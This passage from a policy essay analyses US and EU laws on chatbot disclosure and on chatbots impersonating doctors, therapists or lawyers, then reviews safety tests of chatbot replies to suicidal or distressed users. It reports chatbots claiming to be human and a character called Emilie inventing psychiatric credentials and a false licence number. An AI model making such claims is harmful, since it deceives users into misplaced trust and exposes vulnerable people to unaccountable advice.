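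The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a provider to notify users that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that it was. It does not set a time for this notice or require the provider to repeat it. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is a machine and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

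The reasonable-person test spares users a notice they don't need, but it lets the provider decide first whether they need one. A company whose app store listing advertises an "AI girlfriend" has a good argument that no reasonable person would be misled when downloading the app. The argument is much less convincing six months later, when the character has described its childhood and the user has stopped thinking about the listing. The law doesn't make clear which moment counts. EU law uses a similar test but requires the notice unless the provider can prove that none was needed, so doubtful cases there are resolved in favor of notice rather than against it.

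Maine applies a test like California's to trade. According to MultiState, a business that uses a chatbot or "any other computer technology" to deal with consumers must tell them they are not engaging with a human if a reasonable consumer would otherwise believe they were. This covers sales and complaints chatbots, which the companion laws in New York and California largely leave out. *RealityTest* found that most people's doubts about whether they are talking to a machine arise in customer service, so Maine's rule may well cover more cases of real confusion than either companion law. It does little for people who become romantically attached to a chatbot, unless a sale is also involved.

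In Utah, many businesses have to disclose their use of AI only if a consumer asks. The state's first law required people in certain regulated occupations to disclose it at the outset, and those engaged in certain other activities to disclose it when asked. In 2025 the legislature extended the duty to disclose when asked to any supplier that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer in a transaction. A separate Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

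A duty to answer truthfully informs users who want to know, without adding a banner for people to ignore. But the most convincing chatbots raise no suspicion, so the people they fool are unlikely to ask. GPT-4.5 usually fooled Jones and Bergen's judges, even though they were on their guard. An opening notice and a truthful answer therefore protect different people, and a law that requires only one of them leaves some users unprotected.

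### Washington's ban on claiming to be human

If the law required only a notice, a chatbot could display "This is an AI" while claiming in conversation to be a human nurse. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is meant to prevent this. From 1 January 2027, operators of companion chatbots must give every user a notice at the start and at least every three hours, or every hour if they know the user is a minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors. They must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from producing anything else that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice.

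Providers must give the notice whether or not anyone would be misled, a difference from California that Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) also points out. Unlike the other states, Washington bans false claims to be human for adults as well as minors. Tobey and colleagues call this the furthest-reaching rule of the twelve and describe it as a requirement to prevent such claims. The statute is slightly weaker, because it requires only reasonable measures to prevent them. A single claim to be human therefore does not prove a violation if the provider took those measures.

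That wording fits the evidence that providers can make such claims rare but can't rule them out. A provider can avoid giving the model contradictory instructions, test it with real users' questions, and filter replies such as "I'm a real person". A company that did none of this would have trouble arguing that it acted reasonably.

Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human may still allow them to evade the question. A chatbot that answers "Are you real?" with "What a funny question! How was your day?" has not claimed to be human, and it's doubtful whether the reply conflicts with the notice. Under the EU guidelines, the same reply is a failure because a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine when a user asks.

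The ban is also broader than it first appears, because a companion can contradict the notice without using the word "human". *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps by going through each as a new user and recording what the design and the characters did. It found 46 instances in which an app presented a character as able to act in the physical world, including by suggesting going out for coffee or taking a walk together, and 11 more in which a character referred to a personal past in the real world. Many ordinary companion conversations will need to change if proposing a coffee date "conflicts with" the notice. Otherwise, a provider can keep nearly all of the illusion as long as its characters don't explicitly claim to be human.

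The statute has no exception for an adult who asks for a character that never admits to being artificial. A court might interpret the word "reasonable" to allow such role-play, but a cautious provider won't want to be the first to test this, because violations fall under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets individual consumers sue (Mayer Brown, 2026). An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, would also have made the operator tell anyone seeking medical advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional, but the final law omits this requirement.

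### One conversation under four laws

Suppose an adult talks to the same character on a companion app from 8 p.m. to midnight. The app store describes the product as an AI companion. At 10:30 p.m. the user asks, "Are you real?" and the character replies, "Of course I am. I'm a woman sitting in my kitchen."

| Time | EU | California | New York | Washington (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00, the conversation starts | Notice required | Notice only if a reasonable person would take the character for a human | Notice required, unless the user has already had one that day | Notice required |
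| 10.30, "Are you real?" | The chatbot should disclose that it is an AI | No rule on the answer, but a false one may trigger the notice | No rule on the answer | The provider must have taken reasonable measures to prevent this reply |
| 11.00, three hours in | Reminders probably required, at no fixed interval | Nothing further for an adult | Reminder required | Reminder required |

In New York, the provider has complied with the companion law throughout, even though its chatbot lied to the user. The eleven o'clock reminder contradicts the lie half an hour after the chatbot told it. If the user had gone to bed at a quarter to eleven, the correction would not have come until the next day. General consumer-protection law might still treat the chatbot's answer as a deceptive practice.

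Under California law, the outcome depends on how a court interprets the chatbot's reply. Before half past ten, the provider could argue that the app's description made a notice unnecessary. That argument is harder to make afterwards, because a reasonable person who asks directly and gets a clear, detailed answer may well believe it. In that case, the law would require a notice that the chatbot is not human.

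Reminders at fixed intervals can also miss people who use a companion often but briefly. Someone who opens the app twelve times a day for twenty minutes at a time spends four hours with the companion but never reaches the three-hour mark, so New York requires only one notice. The statutes also don't define when a conversation is "continuing", so a provider could argue that a short break restarts the three-hour count. A duty to answer truthfully avoids both problems because it applies whenever a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

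### Whether companion users already know

Most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine, at least in the sense that they could answer correctly if asked. People generally download these products because they want an artificial companion, and the women Feng and colleagues interviewed had even built or modified theirs themselves. Telling such users that the companion is an AI gives them no new information.

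Some apps make it harder for users to tell whether they are talking to a machine. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, one of the five apps they studied, lets human users chat with one another and also sends many unsolicited messages from AI characters, without clearly showing which are which. Even the researchers could not always tell. Another app, Paradot, gives its characters a job and a home city, as a dating profile would. The study describes the apps as they were in November 2025, and the researchers did not ask users what they believed, so it can't show how many people these designs confuse. It does show that a user who knows the app contains AI characters may still not know whether a particular message came from one. A label on each message would help far more with this than a reminder every three hours. Children and people with dementia may also be mistaken in ways that a sign-up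 screen doesn't correct.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended the state's reminders in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He accepted that "you know it's an AI", but said people start to treat the chatbot like a human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. On this theory, reminders are useful even for users who already know they are talking to a machine. Experiments can test parts of this psychological claim.

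### What disclosure does to sales and persuasion

The best-known evidence on the effects of disclosure predates modern chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from either human workers or a voice chatbot. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

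One can read the drop in sales as the cost of disclosure or as proof that disclosure works. If four out of five buyers decline once they learn that a machine is calling, the caller's identity mattered to their decision, and the undisclosed sales relied on their mistaking it for a person. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep quiet, which makes voluntary disclosure unreliable. Luo and colleagues found that revealing the chatbot later in the call reduced sales less, but the EU's rule prevents this delay by requiring disclosure at the first interaction. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to 2026, because the calls followed a tight script and customers had little experience of talking machines. Those with more experience reacted less strongly.

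Disclosing that an AI wrote an argument seems to do little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds.

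*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held with a language model that argued against it. Some thought they were talking to an AI tool and others to a human expert. Confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts in both groups.

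These findings count against the hope, shared by Harari, that labels will protect democratic debate from persuasive machines. Readers of labelled messages know where the messages came from and are persuaded anyway. The evidence is limited, because "Expert AI model" is a rather flattering label and neither study involved a machine that someone had come to trust over months. But when facts and arguments persuade people, there's no obvious reason for a label to reduce the effect, and it isn't clear that it should, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a chatbot. The notice still lets people decide whether to have the conversation at all, as Luo's customers did when they hung up.

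### What disclosure does to attachment

Labels have a clearer effect on comfort. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional experiences and received sympathetic replies generated by an AI. The researchers attributed some of the replies to a human. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People evidently value the thought that someone cares about them, and lose it when they are told a reply came from an AI.

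Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for closeness. They had 492 people briefly exchange personal questions and answers, a standard way to make strangers feel close. The paper's title states the main result: *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human*. Participants who knew their partner was an AI still developed some closeness to it, but less.

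This gives Bores's theory some support, since believing that a partner is artificial does weaken the bond. But the experiments compared people who thought their partner was human with people who thought it was a machine. A companion user who gets the three-hour reminder already believes the companion is a machine, so the reminder can only bring that belief back to mind, which is likely to have a smaller effect. The exchanges were also brief and between strangers, so they are weak evidence about someone who has spoken to the same character every night for a year.

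### Whether reminders can hurt

In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and communication, argue that compulsory reminders may harm users without helping them. They say people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it isn't human and become attached regardless. Some confide in it precisely because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so reminding them that it is one might encourage them to confide more. They add that for someone with few other relationships, being reminded that their one source of support is not a person may be painful. They want research into when reminders protect people and when providers should withhold them.

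Their earlier work makes the concern plausible. *Too human and not human enough* (2022), which they wrote with three other researchers, analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health. Like the Replika user whom Knox and colleagues quote, some felt obliged to look after the companion, and they were hurt when it behaved unlike a person. The posts can't show how common this is, since people who write about their distress on a forum are not typical users. Rubin's studies also support the concern. If an AI label makes the same sympathetic words less comforting, a reminder that the companion is a machine may reduce the comfort it gives to the users who need it most.

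One small study is evidence against the idea that knowing a listener is a machine by itself ruins the support. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, had 98 people talk about either their feelings or plain facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. A person replied in every case. Talking about feelings helped as much when people thought the listener was a machine. At least in a single conversation, people could believe they were confiding in software and still benefit, though the participants were students, not isolated people.

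None of these experiments compared lonely, long-term users of companion chatbots who got a reminder every three hours with similar users who got none. Providers could easily run that experiment, which would test New York's rule directly. Until someone does, the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe is a reasonable worry but not an established effect, and the benefit that Bores expects has no firmer support.

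The worry about disrupting a user's attachment to a chatbot applies only to timed reminders. A notice before the first conversation comes before any attachment has formed, and a truthful answer goes to a user who asked for it. New York's reminder is due at set intervals, whether the user is discussing a film or has just admitted to thoughts of suicide, when the same statute's crisis protocol should already be directing them to human help. The EU's approach lets a provider wait for a better moment, but it is harder to enforce. A permanent label beside the conversation would keep the disclosure visible without interrupting, although users may soon stop noticing it.

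## Bans on posing as a doctor, therapist or lawyer

A chatbot can admit to being software and still claim to be a licensed therapist, so telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't settle whether it may pose as a professional. Licensing law already protects the public from unlicensed people in two ways. It reserves certain titles, such as psychologist and attorney, for people with a licence. It also reserves certain work, such as removing an appendix or representing a client in court, which an unlicensed person may not do even if they admit their lack of training. For most professions in New York, practising without a licence is a felony, while using a professional title without one is a misdemeanour.

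Laws about chatbots adopt either a title rule, which limits what a chatbot may claim about itself, or a work rule, which limits what it may do for the user. A few adopt both. A work rule can therefore forbid good advice along with bad.

### Rules about titles

California has long forbidden unlicensed people to use words and letters, such as "M.D.", that imply a licence to practise a health profession. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, applies those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI systems, and covers both their advertising and how their products behave. It also forbids them to imply that a licensed human is giving the advice when none is. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other clinicians enforce the law. AB 489 restricts how a chatbot is presented, not the advice it gives, so a symptom checker called "Anna Reed, M.D." would break the law even if every answer were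 right.

AB 489 doesn't apply to a chatbot that calls itself a lawyer. Several states' companion-chatbot laws prohibit providers from programming or permitting a chatbot to claim that it is a mental health professional. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, also restricts claims about other licensed professions, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. A chatbot posing as a dietitian could badly hurt someone with an eating disorder by advising them on how little to eat.

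Providers can comply with a title rule fairly easily. They can stop offering characters with medical titles, and extend the tests and filters that catch claims to be human so that they also catch false credentials. Diep's neurosurgeon experiment suggests that an instruction to be honest probably won't be enough by itself.

A rule that only bans chatbots from claiming a professional title leaves a gap, because a chatbot can act like a therapist without using the word. For example, it could open with "What brings you here today?", ask about the user's childhood and propose twelve weekly sessions, all without claiming to hold a licence.

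### Rules about the work

Illinois closed this gap for therapy in August 2025. Under its law, only a licensed professional may provide therapy, so a company may not offer it to the public through a chatbot, even if the chatbot isn't presented as a therapist. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and note-taking, but may not let it make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with their clients. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

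Nevada's law, from the same year, bars a provider from claiming that its system can deliver professional mental health care. It also bars a provider from offering a system that it has specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. A general-purpose assistant that comforts a grieving widow is probably outside this ban, because its provider didn't program it specifically for therapy. Illinois leaves similar room for a provider that doesn't offer therapy. These laws can therefore keep out a product that clinicians designed for depressed people, while the same people go on confiding in a general-purpose assistant.

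Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. Its 2025 law requires disclosure and restricts providers from selling what users reveal about their health or using it to target advertisements. A provider gains a legal defence if it involves licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, tests it for safety and files a written policy with the state. This gives companies a reason to bring in clinicians, whereas Illinois's law gives them a reason to leave the state or to call the product "wellness coaching" in the hope that the law won't apply.

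Bans have been more popular than Utah's approach. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Connecticut has a rule for minors only. According to Tobey and colleagues, a provider may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. This rule is hard to comply with because almost any language model can imitate a counsellor.

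### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania is testing whether ordinary licensing law can stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users create characters for themselves and others to talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

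The investigator told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help. It replied that technically it could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia". The licence number it gave, PS306189, is not valid for practising medicine in the state. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

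The suit relies on Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice, medicine and surgery" without a licence. A court can order an offender to stop without proof that the conduct injured anyone. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI chatbot calls itself a doctor* (2026), the state argues that the company practised medicine unlawfully because its system claimed to be a licensed doctor and used the title of psychiatrist. In the exchange recounted in the complaint, Emilie offered an assessment but never carried one out, so the court would have to decide whether claiming to be a doctor and offering an assessment are enough, and the words "attempt to offer" help the state on that question.

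According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play. It also argues that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that a user who has read that a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

Reliance would matter a great deal if a patient were suing for compensation, but it matters less under a statute that doesn't require an injured patient. The company's better argument is that a character in a story doesn't hold itself out as a doctor, any more than an actor in a hospital drama does. "You are her patient" reads like the premise of a play. But the investigator then asked about his own state and (as far as the chatbot could tell) his own depression, and the reply included a licence number, which is useful only for checking whether a doctor is genuine. That goes beyond playing a character, as it would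 if an actor gave an audience member a licence number and offered to assess their symptoms.

It also matters who made up each part of the fiction. A user created Emilie, so the company can blame that user for the premise, but the model apparently made up the number in reply to a question. Licensing law was not written for a fiction produced partly by a user and partly by a model, and Pennsylvania deals with this by holding the company responsible for "allowing" the character to talk to the public as a doctor.

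The 45,500 interactions don't show how many people believed Emilie, and the investigator did not. Other chatbot characters have also posed as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, in which a reporter presented made-up symptoms to doctor characters and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. On some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description first. Those results are weaker evidence of deception, because a user who has just invented a doctor knows where the character came from, whereas someone who finds Emilie through a search does not know who made the character or why.

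Governor Josh Shapiro's administration evidently thinks existing law covers chatbots that claim professional titles. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* lists four new rules for companion chatbots that the governor has asked legislators to pass, such as requiring reminders that no human is replying, and none concerns professional claims. The state has also set up a twelve-member task force and a form for residents to report chatbots that practise without a licence.

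The Commonwealth Court, where the state filed the case, does not appear to have ruled on its request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. The court may never rule, because the platform may close. On 12 October the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision, and that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a government's action to enforce its regulations, so Pennsylvania could probably continue. If the platform closes, though, there will be no conduct left to stop, and the legal question will have to be tested in a case against another company.

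### New York's S7263

A bill in New York shows how easily a ban on impersonation can become a ban on advice. Its first version, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have stopped chatbots from "providing any medical or psychological advice", whoever they claimed to be. The version that became S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), dropped that clause. It still forbade "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime, or would break the rules on practising law, if a human gave it without a licence. It covered professions from medicine to architecture and let people sue for their actual losses. A provider could not escape liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine.

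The lawyer Oliver Roberts criticized this text in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He pointed out that the bill's title referred to impersonation, but a provider could be liable even if its chatbot made no false claim of a licence, used no fake credential, did not try to hide that it was an AI and plainly stated that it was not a lawyer. The bill did not define "substantive" or what it means to "permit" an answer, so providers could not tell whether they would be liable for every stray reply or only for failing to take precautions. It did not distinguish a chatbot that advises the public from one that helps a lawyer draft. It also exempted developers that license their technology to another company, although those developers often control most of how the model behaves.

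Most of this is right, but the bill forbade only substantive answers that a human would need a licence to give. New York's courts have long allowed people without a licence to publish general legal information, but chatbots do something between publishing and advising. Unlike a self-help book on evictions, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot applies the law to what a tenant tells it.

Kristen Gonzalez, the senator who sponsored the bill, replied to this kind of criticism in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026). She wrote that people could still ask a chatbot questions and get general guidance, provided it did not claim a professional licence when it answered. She wanted chatbots that invent a licence to face the same standard as people who do. Her description fits a rule against claiming false titles, but the bill at that point had no exception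 for chatbots that claimed no licence. It is also hard to reconcile with the sponsors' own memo, which, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, said the aim was to ensure that professional advice comes only from licensed humans.

A committee of lawyers supported the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but thought it too broad. It asked legislators to regulate one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. It worried that a single rule for professions as different as optometry and land surveying would be hard to enforce and would discourage legitimate uses of AI.

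In May 2026 the New York State Senate reprinted the bill with a much narrower rule. An operator may not "knowingly permit such chatbot to impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" of a covered profession in a way that would be unlawful for a human. The new version drops the phrase "substantive response" and the right to sue. The attorney general would enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would still be no defence, but operators would not be liable if a user deliberately got around their terms of service or safeguards. The list of professions is still long, so legislators accepted Roberts's main point but not the bar committee's.

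Whether a provider acted "knowingly" will also be disputed. The text treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, but not as knowing that their own chatbot has claimed to. A provider whose chatbot calls itself a doctor once, against its instructions, has probably not knowingly permitted this, but it probably has if it does nothing after fifty complaints. This resembles a duty to take reasonable measures, except that a provider has less reason to look for problems if ignorance protects it.

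The exception for users who evade safeguards would not have helped Character.AI much, because the investigator found Emilie through the site's search function without evading any safeguards.

S7263 is not law. Dechert reported that the Senate passed the amended version on 26 May, but LegiScan's record of the bill, *NY S07263*, says it was amended that day and shows no vote. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June. An Assembly bill with the same rule, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), had come close to a vote a few days earlier. Both bills lapse when the two-year session ends this month, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The chatbot law that New York enacted in October is for minors.

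### One answer about an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant in Brooklyn sends a chatbot a photo of an eviction notice, mentions that the heating has been broken for two months, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies: "Your landlord can't evict you with this notice alone, only with a court order. If court papers arrive, respond by the deadline and tell the judge about the broken heating, which may reduce the rent you owe." Another tenant gets the same reply, except that it begins with "As your lawyer".

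| Rule, if it applied to this conversation | The answer alone | The answer with "As your lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | Lawful | Lawful under this rule, which covers only health professions |
| Colorado's clause (from 2027) | Lawful | Probably unlawful |
| S7263 as first written | Probably unlawful, because it advises a particular tenant on a particular dispute | Probably unlawful, for the same reason |
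| S7263 as amended | Probably lawful | Unlawful if the operator knowingly permits it |

Under the original S7263, the three words make almost no difference, which illustrates Roberts's objection. The provider would have risked liability for telling a tenant something useful and true. The risk was smaller than it looks, because the tenant could sue only for actual losses, and good advice rarely causes any. But a provider can't know in advance which answers about evictions will be wrong, so the safe course would have been to tell every tenant to see a lawyer.

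Under the amended bill and Colorado's clause, the chatbot could still give the tenant the same information but couldn't claim to be a lawyer. That claim matters to the tenant as well as to the law. A tenant with a lawyer may reasonably assume that someone is tracking the court date and that the landlord can't demand to see what the tenant has confided, but neither assumption is safe with a chatbot.

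### Trust and accountability

The argument for restricting professional titles is that patients rely on licences because they can seldom judge a doctor's knowledge for themselves. A licence means that an examiner has tested the doctor's knowledge and that a board can stop the doctor from practising after a serious mistake. A chatbot that falsely claims to have a licence gains the same trust without either safeguard. If Emilie, the chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, had given a patient dreadful advice, the medical board would have had no psychiatrist to discipline.

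This argument is strong, and there are few good objections to it. A false claim to a licence has no honest use outside fiction and training exercises, and banning it doesn't deprive users of information. Roberts himself proposed a law against falsely claiming to be licensed, falsely claiming that a human professional has reviewed an answer, and using protected titles misleadingly.

The same argument is weaker for work rules. Users' trust is less misplaced once a chatbot has made clear that it isn't a lawyer, though some will still rely on it too much. A provider has no licence to revoke, but courts can hold it liable, and it usually has more money than a struggling solo practitioner. Work rules also face greater constitutional risk because they restrict advice itself, and the Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* concerned a limit on what therapists may say to clients.

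A work rule makes the most sense for therapy. A tenant can check a court deadline, and the information is useful whoever supplies it. But treatment for depression lasts weeks or months, and a patient who is getting worse may be the last to notice. A human therapist is supposed to notice, and can call a colleague, a relative or an ambulance. If a chatbot can't do this, calling it a "companion" instead of a "therapist" doesn't make it safer. This risk supports requiring someone to watch over the patient, but it doesn't obviously support banning the software even where a clinician would supervise it, as the Illinois law largely does for therapeutic conversations.

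### Access and competition

A work rule most hurts people who can't afford a professional. The tenant in Brooklyn, for example, may have no lawyer to call if a chatbot can't answer. Roberts expects providers to disable anything close to legal help, and people who represent themselves in court to suffer most. *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, from another law firm, AGG, raises a similar worry about health. Chatbots built into patient portals give people information about their own care while a licensed professional remains involved, but the word "substantive" left the chatbots' operators unsure what they could offer.

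The objection is strong, but it holds only if the advice is worth having, which depends on how accurate chatbots are and what people would do without them. It is much weaker against a rule that only bans chatbots from claiming a professional title, because the tenant would lose only a false belief about who is helping.

Professions also gain when the law keeps cheaper rivals out. In North Carolina, dentists complained about the low prices that beauticians and others charged for whitening teeth, and a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered these competitors to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not automatically immune from competition law. Roberts thinks S7263 could similarly be a windfall for lawyers because it would suppress cheaper sources of information.

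People on both sides have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. The bar committee that backed the New York bill is made up of people who sell legal advice, though it asked for a narrower law, and Roberts founded an AI company, Wickard.ai. It is more useful to look at how each kind of rule affects competition. A title rule lets a chatbot compete with lawyers on price and quality as long as it doesn't pose as a lawyer, so there is little reason to be suspicious when lawyers support one. A work rule removes the chatbot as a competitor, so a profession that asks for one should have to show that the public is safer with no answer than with the chatbot's.

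## How often chatbots give dangerous advice, and what people would do without them

Showing that the public is safer with no answer than with a chatbot's requires measuring both how often chatbots give dangerous answers and what happens to people who don't get a chatbot's answer. Researchers have studied dangerous answers extensively, mostly by sending chatbots scripted messages and grading the replies, but have done very little research on what happens to people without them. Providers replace their models within months, so many published failure rates describe models that few people still use.

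### Suicidal users

In 2025 Ryan McBain's team at RAND, a research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide, which experts had ranked by risk, to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times each. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. All three models declined to answer the riskiest questions, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models always answered the safest ones. Between those extremes, the models answered high-risk questions about as readily as very safe ones. Gemini answered far less often than the others, so it must have withheld some useful information as well as some dangerous information. Providers have since replaced all three models.

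McBain, Cantor and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a good reply to a suicidal person, in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025). According to a later review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored trained mental health professionals, GPT-4o scored about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about as well as untrained school staff. Recognising a good reply is easier than giving one in the middle of a long conversation, so these scores are weak evidence of what replies a user would have received.

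Current chatbots nearly always point a suicidal user towards help at first, but they differ widely in how long they keep doing so after the user refuses. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

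It isn't obvious whether it is better for a chatbot to keep repeating a referral. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Suicide-prevention training teaches people to find out what is stopping the person from getting help, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about this. The chatbots that stopped repeating the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, whereas the training aims to connect the person with outside help.

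Chatbots do worse when teenagers hint at suicide than when they state it directly. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built on simulated conversations with adolescents, found that chatbots failed its safety criteria 43.3% of the time. Adding an instruction about teenage users lowered the rate to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

Most of these tests reach the model without the instructions and filters that a provider adds to its product, so the products could be safer than these results. Tests of finished products are only partly reassuring. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated crises in the chatbots' public interfaces and recorded a "high-intensity harm rate" of 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5, although both asked a suicidal teenager about her intentions in their first reply.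 Some of the harmful replies were warm and sympathetic, so a filter that looks for hostile or explicit content would probably miss them. The campaign group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas of OpenAI's product for teenagers, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Another October report, described by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents.

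### Distress that comes out gradually

People often mention their troubles in passing while asking for something else. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether chatbots notice. They and three mental health support workers in London wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking pasta or replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of seriousness. In the depression version, for example, the user mentions sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding people. They put all five signs in the last message of some conversations and spread them out in others, with one sign in every fifth message.

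Two of the support workers defined a good reply for each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the danger first. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026, and another language model graded the final replies. The table shows how often each model met the support workers' standard.

| Model | All five signs in one message | The same signs spread out |
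|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same reply whether a person stated their distress clearly or revealed it gradually. But four of the models did far worse when the signs came out gradually, so a provider that tests its chatbot only on clear statements of distress will overestimate how well it protects people.

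GPT-5.5 suggested at least some support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, despite its 3% result, because the standard usually required more than that. A reply that falls short of the standard is inadequate but not necessarily dangerous, so the 3% is not a rate of harm. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off and without provider instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

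### Delusional users

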